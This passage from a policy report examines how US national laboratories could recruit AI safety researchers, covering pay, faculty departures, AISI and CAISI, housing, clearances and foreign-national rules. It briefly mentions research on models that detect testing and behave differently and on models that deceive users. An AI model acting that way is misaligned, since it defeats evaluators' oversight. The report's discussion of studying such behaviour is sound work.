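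Universities are losing some of the professors these plans depend on. TuttoTech's *Le Big Tech svuotano le università* (2026) reports that The Atlantic counted more than 80 current and former professors at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind, and that observers thought the real number was higher. Anthropic's recruits included the head of electrical engineering and computer sciences at Berkeley, the campus next to Berkeley Lab.

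The Information made its own list of departures in 2026, which was relayed in 张's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign both joined Meta. Li is known for research on making machine learning robust and trustworthy, so she is the kind of professor a laboratory would want for a joint appointment.

The Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two* cites a study by Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin that found 211 departures of AI faculty from North American universities between 2004 and 2018, 149 for industry jobs and 62 to found start-ups. That is about 14 a year. The Atlantic's count of people at four companies is not a yearly rate, so it can't show how much faster professors are leaving now.

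*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked academic papers to Census employment records for 42,000 AI researchers in the United States. Companies employed 68% of them by 2019, up from 48% in 2001, according to the researchers' column on bb.lv, *Специалисты по ИИ получают пару миллионов USD в год* (2026). Those who moved permanently from universities to companies earned 63% more than similar people who changed jobs within academia. They also published 65% fewer papers a year, according to *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, a summary of the same research.

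Researchers under 40 were about six times as likely to leave a university as older ones, according to 爱范儿. This is a problem for fellowships because young researchers are the easiest for a laboratory to recruit but also the most likely to go to a company.

Money is only part of the reason researchers join AI companies. Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor who joined Google DeepMind, said she needed the data, computing and budget that safety research on frontier models requires. A joint appointment at Berkeley Lab could have given her some computing, but not access to Google's models.

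AI companies are also hiring outside machine learning. *AI poaching*, a Washington Post article reprinted in Jewish World Review, reports that OpenAI has recruited specialists in black holes and string theory, and that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman joined its safety division. If OpenAI thinks a mathematician can learn safety research, Argonne's physicists probably can too, but AI companies may also start recruiting them.

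A laboratory's best prospects are professors who want to keep teaching. Companies used to let many academics keep a part-time university post, and professors disagree about whether that has become less common, according to Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025). Where a company insists on full-time work, a laboratory can offer a day or two a week. Some academics turn down company jobs altogether. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, the legal scholar Frazier (2026) warns that society could lose the expertise it needs to govern what those companies build.

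The departures also leave doctoral students without their supervisors. Berkeley Lab could offer some of those students, who would already know the field, a co-supervisor and a place to finish their research.

### Leave to try a company

Sandia has run an entrepreneurial leave programme since 1994. Employees can leave to start a business or help one expand, and Sandia normally guarantees them a job if they return within two years.

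The programme's purpose is to get laboratory technology into commercial use. A researcher who founded a company to sell Sandia's software for testing AI models would fit it well. A researcher with an ordinary job offer from OpenAI probably wouldn't, so a laboratory that wanted to let its safety researchers try working at an AI company would need a broader rule.

A search found no current return rate for laboratory staff, but the evidence from universities is discouraging. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expects most of his colleagues on leave at AI companies to stay there, 张 reports. He said it would be very hard to give up a company's resources and return to working with graduate students who have little equipment. In the Census study, about 70% of those who moved were still at companies five years later. If three members of a twelve-person team took leave and 30% came back,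 the laboratory would get about one back.

That one person could be valuable, because she would know how a company studies its newest models, even if a confidentiality agreement stopped her from sharing the details. But on a three-year project, someone who left after the first year and took the full two years of leave would return just as the funding ran out.

Leave may help recruitment more than retention. A new graduate who fears that a laboratory job will keep her from working at an AI company might accept it if she could later take leave to work at one. But she could return owning shares in a company whose models her team examines, and the laboratory would have to keep her off that work or ask her to sell the shares.

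## Public mission and location as reasons to accept or refuse

A researcher with offers from both Livermore and Anthropic would give up at least $127,436 a year in advertised pay by choosing Livermore. Some people would accept that to do public work or live where they want. Others would refuse a laboratory because of its location even if the pay were equal. Surveys give a rough idea of how many people think each way, but public employers that already hire safety researchers for less than companies pay are more useful evidence.

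### What AI researchers say they want

The most relevant survey, *Career Preferences of AI Talent* (Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2020), is several years old. The researchers emailed 2,325 people who had written AI dissertations at top-ranked US universities between 2014 and 2018. Between November 2019 and January 2020, 254 of them (11%) completed the survey. The respondents were representative in gender, nationality and country of employment, but people with no interest in government may have been less likely to answer questions from a policy research centre.

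Respondents rated how much nine factors mattered to them in a job, then rated how attractive a typical job in each of five sectors was on those factors.

| Factor | Called it extremely important | Typical government job |
|---|---|---|
| Growth opportunities, colleagues, freedom to pursue research interests | 64–70% each | Lowest of the five sectors |
| Interesting technical challenges | 64–70% | Below academia and large companies |
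| Salary | About half | Unattractive, but above non-profits |
| Location | About half | Below academia and large companies |
| Social impact | About half | Somewhat attractive |
| Computing and data | Fewer | Above small companies and non-profits |
| Family | Fewer | Below academia and large companies |

Pay mattered less to respondents than colleagues and research freedom, which is encouraging for the laboratories. But social impact was no more important than pay, and it counted for less when respondents explained their choice of first job after the doctorate. A laboratory that relied on its public mission alone would neglect what these researchers cared about most. It would probably do better to hire one or two respected researchers first, because later candidates would consider who their colleagues would be.

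The survey asked about government jobs, not national laboratories. A job at Berkeley Lab may look more like an academic one, and academia was the most attractive sector overall. The pay gap has also changed since 2019, so someone who ranked research freedom above salary then might think differently now.

US citizens gave somewhat different answers, which matters for posts that require a Q clearance. When choosing their first job, 42% of citizens counted social impact among their main considerations and 41% counted salary, while 61% of international graduates working in the United States counted salary. Citizens were also more likely to consider a government job.

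Across the whole sample, 31% would consider working for the government, but recruiters had approached fewer than one in five about a government job. In interviews with current and former staff of seven laboratories for *Strengthening the National Labs' Workforce*, Brouns (2024) similarly found that students often didn't know about laboratory jobs and that personnel departments lacked money to recruit in fields such as AI. Some suitable people may therefore work elsewhere because no laboratory contacted them, rather than because they turned one down.

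Newer sources disagree about how much pay matters to AI workers. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, claims in a 2025 report that they care about pay but care more about advanced projects and the freedom to experiment. IT Brew's *What top AI talent wants* (2025) lists a competitive salary, job security and work–life balance among the factors that AI professionals consider very important to long-term satisfaction. The consultancy Pearl Meyer claims that pay is the main reason for over 60% of departures by AI staff, but it does so while promoting its own salary survey.

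People may choose a job for the research and later leave it for the money. That would reconcile these findings and fit the departures from Sandia after three to seven years. If so, a laboratory should advertise the research when it recruits and save some of its salary budget for later raises.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the British government, tests companies' most powerful models before release. In 2026 it was hiring for its Model Transparency team, which studies problems such as models that detect when they are being tested and behave differently. Its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advertisement describes work close to what a laboratory team would do, including using sparse autoencoders and other interpretability methods to detect misalignment, and running experiments on open-weight models.

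AISI expected to pay £85,000 to £95,000 for this role, or up to £115,000 for an exceptional candidate. At an assumed $1.30 to the pound, the usual range is about $111,000 to $124,000, well below the $146,340 minimum for Livermore's lower machine learning grade. AISI's highest advertised salary, £145,000, would be about $189,000. AISI also pays 28.97% of base salary into a pension, but this is only about £12,800 at the usual level, because £44,195 of the salary is base pay and the rest is a technical allowance.

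AISI's maximum pay hasn't risen with the market. It was already £145,000 in an earlier advertisement, copied in IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*. AISI has since raised the base salary at that level by £2,755 and cut the allowance by the same amount.

Even so, AISI has more than 100 technical staff. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jade Leung, who became its chief technology officer, previously led OpenAI's governance team. Other staff came from Anthropic. These hires are good evidence that a public employer can recruit safety researchers from leading companies. However, AISI's staff also work on subjects such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and it doesn't publish how many of them work on interpretability.

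It is less clear how long they stay. A search found no attrition rate for AISI, only news about its leaders:

- Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, was director in December 2025 and later had the title of interim director.
- Leung became vice-chair in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).
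- In October AISI was inviting expressions of interest in a research director post, which doesn't necessarily mean that Summerfield was leaving.
- By 30 November the directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

Changes at the top say little about whether a researcher on £90,000 stays for three years.

The staff's motives are also hard to establish. Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*, described them as people who had "answered the call", but one would expect a director to say that. *Reflections on AISI* gives a more direct account, by someone who worked there. The writer joined because AISI was in government, and thought it had enormous power to create safe and beneficial alternatives to risky actions. The account adds that some of AISI's work is good simply because it is an independent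 organisation full of talented people.

AISI also lets researchers study several companies' models before release, advise ministers and review companies' safety claims, which a laboratory might not. Someone who took a lower salary to do that work would have little reason to choose Argonne if it could offer only older open-weight models. AISI's location is more like Berkeley's than Los Alamos's, because it is in London, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, and a researcher can change jobs between the two without moving house.

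### The US center and non-profit groups

The American counterpart of AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. Its budget is about $10 million a year, against AISI's £66 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. A laboratory team of twelve would cost roughly $5.8 million a year, equivalent to more than half of CAISI's budget. Even a small team would therefore add a lot to the government's capacity for this work, which could help with recruitment.

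CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, hired Paul Christiano in 2024 as its head of AI safety. He had led research on aligning language models at OpenAI, so the US government has attracted at least one leading alignment researcher. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after the change of president. A search found no headcount, advertised salaries or record of departures for CAISI up to late 2026, so there is too little evidence to judge from its experience how far a mission makes up for low pay.

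A change of government is a risk for any public employer, but British support for AISI has grown so far. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The White House had recently proposed cutting Argonne's budget by a fifth, which might matter to a candidate comparing Argonne with AISI.

Non-profit groups such as METR and Redwood Research also employ safety researchers who could work for companies. Like a laboratory, they can promise independence from the companies, but they don't have to justify salaries to the Department of Energy. A search found no current pay ranges for either group, so it is unclear whether they pay less than companies. The Alan Turing Institute (2026), a British research charity, advertised a permanent research post at £96,000 to £115,000, close to AISI's pay.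 In the 2020 survey, non-profits scored best on social impact and well on colleagues, yet only 34% of respondents would consider working for one, about the same share as for government.

### What 3,700 applications mean

In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research organisation, announced that it had chosen its 2026 AI safety fellows from 3,700 applicants, so many people want to do public work on AI safety. But the fellows work on policy, such as how the government should evaluate models before using them, and many applicants may never have trained a neural network.

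The number also doesn't measure how many applicants would turn down a company. People usually apply for several jobs at once, so an FAS applicant could easily have applied to Anthropic too. In *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), a survey of computing students in Canada and the United States, 65% of the final-year students and recent graduates had applied to at least one large technology company.

If 5% of the 3,700 could do interpretability research, and one in ten of those would choose a laboratory over a company, there would be about 18 recruits, enough for one team if all were willing to live in the same place. If only 1% had the skills, there would be about four. These percentages are guesses, and a laboratory could learn more by asking its own candidates what other offers they had and which job they took.

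### Doing more good inside a company

Many safety researchers think they can do the most good at the companies that own the models, which also pay more than the national laboratories. If a researcher at OpenAI finds that an unreleased model deceives its users, she can show the result to the people who train it, who may be able to fix it before release. Someone at Argonne who found the same behavior in an older open-weight model would have to publish a paper and hope the companies acted on it. Anca Dragan gave a similar reason for leaving Berkeley for Google DeepMind.

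Some people who left AI companies disagree. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had taken second place to products and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI the same year because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly, and later founded a non-profit. Critics also argue that safety research inside a company can help it release more powerful models sooner, by solving just enough problems to make each release acceptable.

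But Leike went directly to Anthropic. He had objected to how one company treated safety work, not to working for a company, so his resignation does little to show that a laboratory could have hired him. Kokotajlo's choice is more encouraging for public employers, though he works on forecasting and policy.

A better argument for working outside the companies is that they may all be pursuing similar research. *Reflections on AISI* warns that a narrow set of strategies may not be enough and expresses hope that independent groups will find others that work. A laboratory could support research that no company wants to pay for, and it could publish unfavorable findings about a model without harming its own sales.

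A researcher might also ask who would do each job if she refused it. Suppose the company's second choice would do the job 90% as well as she would, while the laboratory has no other suitable candidate. Joining the company would add only a tenth of the value of her work there, because the second choice would have done the rest. She would do more good at the laboratory even if each study were worth only half as much as one at the company. The argument fails if the company is short of good people and would hire both candidates. Senior interpretability researchers are scarce, so the argument probably applies better to someone early in her career.

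A laboratory's mission can also put people off. Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) surveyed AI professionals about working for the Department of Defense. The title of their report, *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"*, quotes one respondent's reason to accept such work and another's reason to refuse it. Livermore would face the same division among recruits. A researcher there could spend all her time on open-weight language models and still dislike working for a laboratory that designs nuclear weapons. She could do public work at Berkeley or Argonne without that objection.

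### Where the laboratories are

Location matters more when people choose a job than when they describe an ideal one. In the 2020 survey, about half of respondents called location extremely important in general, but 63% named it as a main reason for choosing their job after the doctorate.

The table lists the sites most likely to matter to a machine learning researcher. The directors of Livermore and Sandia described the difficulties at their labs in January 2024, as ExchangeMonitor reported. The difficulties listed for the other sites are judgements based on their locations.

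| Site | Where it is | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Berkeley | Next to the university, in the Bay Area | Housing costs |
| SLAC | Menlo Park, next to Stanford | Housing costs |
| Livermore | Eastern edge of the Bay Area | Cost of living, hybrid work in classified programmes |
| Sandia, California site | Next to Livermore | House prices and rents |
| Sandia, main site | Albuquerque, New Mexico | Schools, crime, health care |
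| Los Alamos | About 30 miles by road from Santa Fe | Few other local employers |
| Oak Ridge | About 25 miles from Knoxville, Tennessee | Few AI employers nearby |
| Pacific Northwest | Richland, about 200 miles from Seattle | Few AI employers nearby |
| Argonne | About 25 miles from Chicago | Far from the largest AI companies |

In GAO's audit, two contractors at the nuclear sites said that a remote location or a high cost of living made it harder to recruit and keep people, and a third mentioned local crime and schools. People Brouns interviewed also named housing costs and remote areas, but many thought interesting research, stable employment and the freedom to pursue their own interests could make up for these drawbacks. Most of them worked or had worked at a laboratory, and people who had refused to move to one might be less optimistic.

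The four Bay Area sites have an advantage in recruiting because a researcher from an AI company could join without moving her family, but she could also return to a company just as easily. Someone in Richland might have to move her family to join OpenAI, so a remote laboratory may keep some people longer. However, GAO's contractors didn't find that this made up for the disadvantages of a remote site.

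### Housing and a partner's job

Lower house prices can make up for a large part of the pay gap. Suppose a suitable house costs $1.2 million near San Francisco and $400,000 near Oak Ridge, and the buyer puts 20% down and borrows the rest for 30 years at 6.5%. The prices are assumed, but the difference between them is realistic.

| | Near San Francisco | Near Oak Ridge |
|---|---|---|
| First payment | $240,000 | $80,000 |
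| Yearly mortgage payments | $72,800 | $24,300 |

The researcher near Oak Ridge would pay about $48,500 less each year for her house. If she earned $185,000 there instead of $350,000 at Anthropic, and tax took 45% of the difference, her take-home pay would be about $90,800 lower. The housing savings would cover a little more than half of that gap. She would also need $160,000 less to buy the house, which matters to someone who has just finished a doctorate. A person who rents a small flat would save much less, and the owner of the San Francisco house might eventually sell it at a large profit.

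Housing costs also change how the laboratories rank. On the same salary, a researcher would be much better off at Oak Ridge than at Berkeley, which is more conveniently located but shares the companies' housing market. Some laboratories in expensive areas pay housing stipends, according to Brouns, but only for short periods. These could help a postdoctoral fellow through her first year but wouldn't help a permanent researcher buy a house.

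A partner's loss of income can cancel the housing saving. If the partner is a software engineer who would earn $70,000 less near Oak Ridge, the household would lose about $38,500 a year after tax at the same rate, or nearly four-fifths of that saving. A partner who can keep a San Francisco job and work remotely loses no income. A nurse or teacher may easily find work near Oak Ridge, but the laboratory may be the only suitable employer for a machine learning researcher.

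Laboratories could help by considering both partners for jobs. Oak Ridge and Los Alamos employ thousands of people in many occupations, so a second job at the same laboratory is sometimes possible. Brouns also found laboratories that offered relocation allowances for hard-to-fill posts, or help paying for child and elder care. These benefits cost far less than matching Anthropic's salary and could matter more to a couple with children.

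### Remote work and satellite offices

An interpretability team studying open-weight models could do much of its work remotely, because researchers can log in to an unclassified supercomputer over the internet. Classified work normally has to happen on site, which is one reason two of GAO's contractors said they couldn't offer as much remote work as their competitors.

Even the weapons laboratories allow some remote work. Sandia had part-time or full-time remote work agreements with nearly 4,000 of its roughly 14,000 employees. Across NNSA's contractors, about 7,800 people, around 14% of the workforce, had telework agreements in April 2024, though not all of them used them. Livermore's director said her laboratory was still working out how to make hybrid work possible, because many people who started their careers during the pandemic expect it. Remote work would be easier for a safety team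 if its staff and computers stayed outside the classified areas.

AISI's policy is a useful model. AISI asks its Model Transparency team to work together in person three days a week and lets some staff use government offices in cities such as Edinburgh and Bristol. Staff can still work from home some of the time, and new researchers have regular contact with experienced ones.

A remote laboratory could also open a small office near the people it wants to hire. Pacific Northwest already has one in Seattle, and Sandia has a site in the Bay Area. Oak Ridge could, for example, keep eight HPC specialists in Tennessee and put four interpretability researchers in Berkeley, perhaps in space borrowed from Berkeley Lab. Because the government judges pay partly by the local market, the Berkeley office might help Oak Ridge justify higher salaries for those four.

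But the four would face Bay Area housing costs, and AI companies could recruit them as easily as they recruit Livermore's staff. The HPC specialists would also find it harder to learn interpretability from colleagues in another time zone.

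## Security clearances and rules on foreign researchers

Researchers who want to work at Livermore may have to wait months for a security clearance, and only US citizens can get one. Foreign researchers need a separate approval even for unclassified work at Argonne or Berkeley, and a 2024 law keeps citizens of four countries out of most of Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia. AI companies must follow visa and export rules, but their foreign recruits don't go through an access review like the Department of Energy's.

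### Who needs a clearance

Research on open-weight models needs no clearance, because it involves no classified information.

The Department of Energy's L clearance is lower than its Q clearance and roughly equivalent to the Defense Department's Secret clearance, according to *Department of Energy Shares FY25 Q2 Security Clearance Processing Metrics* (2025), an article on ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with security clearances.

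Some safety research needs a Q clearance. To check whether a chatbot gives correct advice on designing a nuclear weapon, someone has to know the correct answer, which is classified. A laboratory could give that job to two or three cleared physicists and leave the rest of the team uncleared.

A weapons laboratory may attach the requirement to a post regardless of what the person studies, as Livermore did with the machine learning job it advertised. If Livermore did the same for an interpretability post, it would exclude every foreign candidate from research on publicly downloadable models.

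### From job offer to classified work

A new hire usually gets a Q clearance in five steps:

1. The laboratory makes an offer that depends on the clearance and checks that she is a citizen.
2. She fills in a long questionnaire about her homes, jobs, finances, foreign contacts and drug use, and gives her fingerprints.
3. Investigators, usually from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), check records and interview people who know her.
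4. Department of Energy officials decide whether she is eligible, using government-wide guidelines.
5. She attends a security briefing and signs a non-disclosure agreement. Even then, she may see only the classified information that her work requires.

ClearanceJobs reported quarterly averages of 144 to 174 days in fiscal 2024 for the Department's Top Secret-level cases, which include Q clearances. Slides attached to the Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026) list monthly averages for the Department's contractors in 2025, including one of 153 days and one of 187. A Q clearance therefore takes about five or six months after the applicant submits the form.

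Defense Department averages are easy to find, but they cover slower cases. The table's figures for Defense Department contractors come from ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) and a later ClearanceJobs article.

| Cases | Period | Top Secret level | Secret level | Cases in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department | Fiscal 2024 | 144–174 days | 82–98 days | Fastest 90% |
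| Energy Department | January–March 2025 | No figure | 96 days | Fastest 90% |
| Energy Department | Two months of 2025 | 153 and 187 days | No figure | Fastest 90% |
| Defense Department | October–December 2025 | 227 days | 156 days | Fastest 90% |
| Defense Department | Later in fiscal 2026 | 243 days | 197 days | All |

Most of these averages leave out the slowest tenth of cases. If nine out of ten people wait 160 days each and the other waits 400, the published average is 160 days, but the average for all ten is 184. In a team of twelve, the chance that at least one person falls in the slowest tenth is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%.

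In a separate review of clearance statistics, GAO found that they omit some time at the start of the process. It also found inaccurate data, including the Department of Energy's figures for one quarter of fiscal 2024.

The wait may have become shorter since 2025. The government progress review *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q3)* reports that DCSA's investigations for high-risk posts, including those with Top Secret clearances, now take 60 days, down from 157. But at the Defense Department, the faster investigations sent many finished cases to the officials who make the decisions, and that step now takes up 126 days of the 243-day process.

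The Department of Energy decides its own clearance cases, so the same backlog may not affect Livermore. The department's contractors received 1,323 Top Secret-level decisions in December 2025, nearly twice as many as in November. At that volume, twelve more applicants would add almost nothing to the workload.

The government rarely refuses security clearances. A Defense Department official told the advisory committee that 98% of applications and reinvestigations end favorably. The Department of Energy's rate may differ, and the figure leaves out people who never apply because they expect foreign relatives or past drug use to count against them.

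A recruit who already has a Top Secret clearance can often transfer it, although access to some weapons information requires further review. This makes it easier for Livermore to hire from defence contractors, but those contractors probably employ few interpretability researchers. People who have a Q clearance don't normally have to repeat the process, because the Department now monitors records continuously and reinvestigates them only when it can't otherwise resolve an alert or something they reported themselves.

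### What a new hire can do while waiting

A new hire at Livermore without a clearance can study open-weight models on unclassified computers such as Tuolumne, a smaller machine with the same design as El Capitan. She could do nearly all of the flattery project on these computers. She can't use classified networks and generally needs an escort in restricted parts of the site, so she would be better off with a desk on the open campus that Livermore shares with Sandia.

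The wait costs much more if the laboratory hired her for classified work and has no unclassified project to pay for her. At the Fermilab rates used earlier, a researcher with a $185,000 salary costs about $40,000 a month, so a five-month wait would cost about $200,000. A recruit with little to do might also accept another offer. The Department can grant interim clearances in exceptional cases, but a laboratory can't count on getting one.

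### Approval for foreign researchers

The Department of Energy's *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (Order 142.3C) replaced the 2021 version, Order 142.3B, on 31 March 2026. It treats everyone without US citizenship as a foreign national, including green card holders. Dual citizens are exempt if they hold US citizenship. The order binds a laboratory once the Department has added it to the laboratory's contract, so some laboratories may still be following the 2021 version.

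To employ a foreign researcher, a laboratory enters a request in a central database. The request covers the information and technology she will use, the parts of the site she will enter, the programme she will work for, and her start and end dates. She also supplies a CV with no gaps in the past ten years. If she has ties to a "country of risk" such as China, she instead fills in a questionnaire about her publications and co-authors, the journals she has reviewed for, her patents and funding, and any immediate relatives who work for that country's government.

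Staff then compare her proposed work with the Science and Technology Risk Matrix, a list of emerging technologies that the Department wants to protect. Many requests also need an indices check, in which other government agencies search their records for information about her. An official who is a US citizen makes the final decision. The Department can delegate most of these decisions to the laboratory's director, who can pass them to another employee.

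The table shows what the order requires for ordinary unclassified work at Argonne.

| Researcher | Checks before she starts | Longest single approval |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen, wherever she was born | None under this order | No limit |
| Canadian citizen born in Canada | CV and site approval | Four years |
| Citizen of another country on the Department's sensitive list | CV, indices check and site approval | Two years |
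| Chinese citizen | Questionnaire, indices check and site approval | Two years |
| Iranian citizen without a green card | As for a Chinese citizen, plus approval from the Secretary of Energy or another top official | Two years |

Birthplace matters as well as citizenship. A Canadian who was born in China goes through the same checks as a Chinese citizen.

When an indices check must be completed before a researcher starts, the order recommends that laboratories enter the request at least 45 days before the start date. It gives no figures for how long the checks take. In an emergency, counterintelligence officers can replace the check with a consultation, but not for hiring.

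A request takes longer if a Chinese citizen would work on a technology that the matrix restricts. The Department's site office must first agree to pursue the request. The laboratory must then explain how the researcher's work would benefit the United States, and an Under Secretary or a delegate makes the final decision. At Argonne, that decision would fall to the office of Darío Gil, who also leads the Genesis Mission. The order doesn't list the restricted technologies, so a laboratory should check whether its AI research is among them before making an offer.

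The approvals last two years, so a Chinese citizen who joined a three-year programme at the start would need a new one, with a new indices check, before the final year. If the approval came late, the team could lose her as she was finishing her main results.

The order also bars people from countries on the sensitive list from directly supervising a laboratory employee who has a clearance, unless a senior official grants a waiver, which lasts two years. If Argonne hired a Chinese interpretability specialist to lead a team that included an HPC engineer with a Q clearance from an earlier project, the engineer would need a different supervisor or Argonne would have to request a waiver.

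A foreign researcher who keeps her university job can use an open-science laboratory's computers more easily, under a user agreement. Users of Office of Science facilities skip the risk-matrix review, although Chinese citizens still need an indices check first. Argonne could therefore work with a Chinese postdoc at the University of Chicago on a shared project without hiring her.

### The ban on citizens of four countries

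Since 15 April 2025, the US has barred citizens and agents of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public areas of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. The ban also covers nuclear weapons factories and sites that directly support nuclear propulsion for the Navy. It is part of the defence act for fiscal 2025, which became law on 23 December 2024.

The Secretary of Energy or the head of NNSA can waive the ban for one person at a time, but must certify to the congressional defence committees that admitting the person is in the national security interest. A waiver would be hard to justify for an alignment researcher who could do the same work at Berkeley.

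It is unclear whether the ban applies to green-card holders. *Congress Poised to Restrict NNSA Labs from Admitting Citizens of Four Countries* (Ambrose, 2024) reported that the final bill exempted permanent residents, but the Department's 2026 order describes the ban without that exemption. A Chinese citizen with a green card should therefore get a written answer from Livermore on whether the ban applies to her before she resigns from another job.

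Livermore might be able to keep some unclassified work outside the ban. Ambrose reported that a statement accompanying the bill allows the government to treat parts of a mixed facility separately, and gives Livermore's National Ignition Facility as an example. An AI office on the open campus might qualify, but the order refers to "any facility" of a weapons laboratory, so Livermore would need the Department to agree. Working from home might not avoid the ban, because the order treats remote use of a laboratory's information or technology as access.

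The ban does not apply to Argonne, Berkeley or Oak Ridge. Senator Marco Rubio proposed a version covering all the Department's laboratories in 2024, but Congress did not adopt it. The order of March 2026 still lists only the weapons laboratories, the factories and the naval propulsion sites. The naval sites might include part of the Idaho site, where the Navy handles spent reactor fuel.

Rules can also tighten after a researcher has joined. In early 2026, noncitizens at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, heard that they could stay for only three years, including time already spent there. According to Physics Today's *NIST to introduce restrictions on non-US citizens* (2026), staff had seen nothing in writing and understood that the limit applied even to green-card holders. Reviews were to start with people from China,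 Russia and four other countries.

In late February, managers told NIST scientists that the decisions were not final. The Department of Energy's order lets laboratories renew their approvals and sets no such limit on how long a researcher can stay. But a foreign candidate who had read about NIST might reasonably worry that a public laboratory could make her leave halfway through a project, and so prefer a company.

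### How much of the candidate pool each rule removes

There doesn't appear to be a public count of AI safety researchers by citizenship. The closest figures are in the think tank MacroPolo's *Global AI Talent Tracker*, which groups researchers with NeurIPS papers by where they earned their first degree. Among the top researchers at US institutions in 2022, about 38% had earned that degree in China, 37% in the United States and 25% elsewhere.

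Turning these shares into citizenship requires some assumptions. Suppose that everyone with an American first degree is a US citizen, that a fifth of the others have become citizens, and that a third of the remaining noncitizens have green cards. Out of 100 top researchers, the rules would then have these effects:

| Job | Researchers excluded | Researchers left |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified work at Argonne or Berkeley | 0 | 100, of whom 50 need access approval |
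| Unclassified work at Livermore, if the ban exempts green-card holders | About 20 | About 80 |
| Unclassified work at Livermore, if it doesn't | About 30 | About 70 |
| Any job that requires a Q clearance | About 50 | About 50 |

The estimate leaves out Russian and Iranian citizens, who would add a few people to the number the ban excludes. It also depends heavily on how many researchers have become US citizens. If two-fifths of those who studied abroad had done so, the clearance rule would exclude about 38 people instead of 50, and the strict version of the ban would exclude about 23 instead of 30.

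The clearance rule therefore excludes far more people than the ban does, and Livermore has some control over it. Livermore could consider at least 70 of the 100 researchers, instead of 50, if it didn't require a Q clearance for research on open-weight models. It could require clearances only for the few posts that involve weapons information.

Based on the 3,700 applications for the FAS fellowships, perhaps 18 people have the right skills and would choose a laboratory over a company. If half of them weren't citizens, requiring Q clearances would leave nine, too few for a team of twelve. Applicants for an American policy fellowship may be more likely than NeurIPS authors to be citizens, so the loss could be smaller.

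### Two timelines

Suppose two US citizens accept offers on the same day, one from Argonne and one from Livermore. The Livermore researcher will first study open-weight models and later work on classified tests of nuclear weapons knowledge. The table uses the two monthly averages from 2025 for her clearance. It also includes these assumed times: two weeks to complete the forms, four weeks' notice at each researcher's old job, ten days for training and computer accounts, and a week between the clearance decision and the first classified work.

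| Step | Argonne | Livermore |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the offer | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Sends in the clearance forms | Not needed | Day 14 |
| Starts the job | Day 28 | Day 28 |
| Runs her first experiment on an open-weight model | Day 38 | Day 38 |
| Receives the clearance decision | Not needed | Day 167 to 201 |
| Starts classified work | Not needed | Day 174 to 208 |

If Livermore has open research ready for her, she can start useful work as soon as her counterpart at Argonne. If it hired her only for the classified tests, it loses another four and a half to five and a half months of her work, or roughly an eighth to a sixth of a three-year programme. The loss recurs with each replacement. A team whose members all need clearances, and which lost a quarter of them each year, would have one or two people waiting for clearances at any time.

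Livermore could shorten the delay by making offers early. A doctoral student who accepts in January and graduates in June could send in her forms as soon as she accepts and have her clearance soon after she arrives.

A Chinese citizen going to Argonne would start somewhat later than the American. If the laboratory entered her access request on day 7 and the approval took the recommended 45 days, she could begin work on day 52 and run her first experiment on day 62. Few candidates would turn down the job over a three-week delay, but some might if the approval had no deadline, especially if their visas depended on having a job.

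## Review of research before publication

Laboratory researchers may have to wait for a review before posting a finished paper. At Los Alamos a paper normally goes to three reviewers, while Berkeley Lab leaves most of the checking to the authors. AI companies also hold papers back, sometimes to protect their products, so choosing a laboratory doesn't necessarily mean having less freedom to publish.

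### What reviewers check

The main rule is Order 241.1C, the Department of Energy's *Scientific and Technical Information Management* (2024). Laboratories must review research results before releasing them, but must also avoid unnecessary delays. A paper can need up to five checks:

| Check | What the reviewer looks for | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Secrets about nuclear weapons or national security | Order 475.2B |
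| Export control | Technical details that may need a government licence before foreigners can have them | Federal export regulations |
| Operational security | Harmless details that together reveal something sensitive | Each site's security rules |
| Patents | Inventions to protect before publication | The laboratory's contract |
| Sponsor approval | Results that the sponsor may restrict or must hear about first | The funding agreement and Order 241.1C |

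Export rules rarely stop an ordinary machine learning paper, because they generally exempt basic research intended for publication. Patents can cause a short delay. In many countries an inventor who publishes before applying for a patent can no longer get one, so the laboratory may ask an author to wait while it files an application.

Operational security covers details that aren't classified. For example, a paper's acknowledgements might name a weapons programme, and its methods section might mention the weeks when most of a computer was unavailable. A reader could combine these details to work out when the programme ran an important calculation.

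Classification rules also cover combinations of unclassified facts. According to Sinkula's *A Handbook for Derivative Classifiers at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2018), two unclassified facts can make a classified statement when an author connects them, and a large collection of unclassified facts can be classified as a whole. The federal regulation on nuclear secrets (eCFR) covers both cases too.

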